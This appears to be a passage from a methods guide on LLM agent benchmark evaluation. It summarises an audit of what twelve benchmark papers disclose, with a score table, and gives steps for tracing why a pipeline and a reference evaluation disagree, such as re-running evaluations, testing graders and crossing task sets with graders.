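Even a sound reference is hard to compare with a pipeline if nobody knows how the reference evaluation was run. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, May 2026) reports an audit prompted by two SWE-bench Verified scores, about ten points apart, for nominally the same model. The reports behind the scores had used different scaffolds, and an afternoon's reading didn't settle which score to cite.

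They scored eight papers on agent benchmarks and four on older benchmarks such as MMLU. Each paper received 0, 0.5 or 1 for how fully it disclosed five things:

| Information | Agent benchmarks, average | Older benchmarks, average |
|---|---|---|
| Version, tasks used and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold, tools and software environment | 0.44 | not applicable |
| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost of running the models | 0.00 | 0.50 |
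| Types of failure, with counts | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | 0.38 | 0.66 |

The agent average is lower because of rows other than scaffold, especially cost and the exact version of the benchmark. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the scaffold row, which applies only to agents, pulls the average down, but leaving it out would lower the average slightly, to 0.36.

None of the eight agent papers identified its software environment by a digest, a fingerprint that changes whenever the contents change. Some gave a version name instead, but developers can later attach that name to different software. A company can also change the model behind a name such as "gpt-4o", so readers may not be able to tell which model produced an undated score.

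Twelve papers are a small sample, and a single auditor scored them in one pass. The auditor found omissions but no false statements, and a low score doesn't mean the evaluation was careless. Still, the original SWE-bench paper scored 0.20 and the best agent paper 0.70, so a pipeline's developers will often have to ask for missing details or guess them.

### Tracing a disagreement to its cause

When a pipeline and a reference study disagree, both need the same inspection. Inspecting only the pipeline will turn up faults, because most benchmarks have some, but it won't show whether those faults caused the disagreement.

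A sensible first step is to run each evaluation again, preferably several times. If the new runs differ from each other as much as the pipeline differs from the reference, chance alone may explain the disagreement. Re-running the reference can also show that its published scores are out of date, as with OSWorld's broken websites. The pipeline and the reference should use the same model version, scaffold, tools and time limits. Otherwise, a difference in settings can be mistaken for a difference in tasks.

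Next, each grader should mark answers whose correct score is already known, such as an empty response, a correct solution and a long answer that lists every possibility. This can take very little work. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes an audit of three benchmarks, including τ-bench, that ran the released grading code without calling any model. The audit needed fewer than 200 lines of benchmark-specific code for each one.

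It also helps to check what evidence a grader uses. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes a medical benchmark, MedAgentBench, that returns a success message when agents try to change patient records, even though no record changes. The grader relies on that message. A pipeline that changed the records and inspected them might justifiably reach a different conclusion from the published one.

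If the cause is still unclear, researchers can combine each set of tasks with each grader, keeping the settings fixed. Taking agents A and B from the earlier example, the results might be:

| | Reference's grader | Pipeline's grader |
|---|---|---|
| Reference's tasks | B leads by 12 points | A leads by 28 points |
| Pipeline's tasks | B leads by 10 points | A leads by 25 points |

Changing the grader reverses the result here, while changing the tasks makes little difference, so the disagreement is about grading. The table doesn't establish which grader is right. To settle that, subject experts should read the answers that the graders marked differently, without knowing which grader gave which mark. If changing the tasks had reversed the result instead, the experts would need to check whether the answer keys were correct, whether the tasks were solvable, and whether both sets tested the same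 ability.

The reviewers should also read some answers on which both graders agree, since graders with the same fault can agree on a wrong score. They need to separate real failures by the agent from broken tasks and grading errors. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) does this for 150 public records of agents' attempts, and warns that treating all three as agent failures leads developers to fix the wrong component. Automated audits can help reviewers choose what to read, but their flags are wrong too often to be used alone.

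Developers should set the rule for repairing or excluding tasks before anyone sees how it affects the ranking. Otherwise, they could drop whichever tasks caused the disagreement and report a match. They should apply the same rule to the automated report and the published evaluation, and publish the results with and without the changes.

If the two evaluations still give different rankings after repair, they may be measuring different abilities, and neither has to be wrong. If the original tasks, grading code or model versions are no longer available, the cause may be impossible to find, and the disagreement is then not good evidence against either evaluation.
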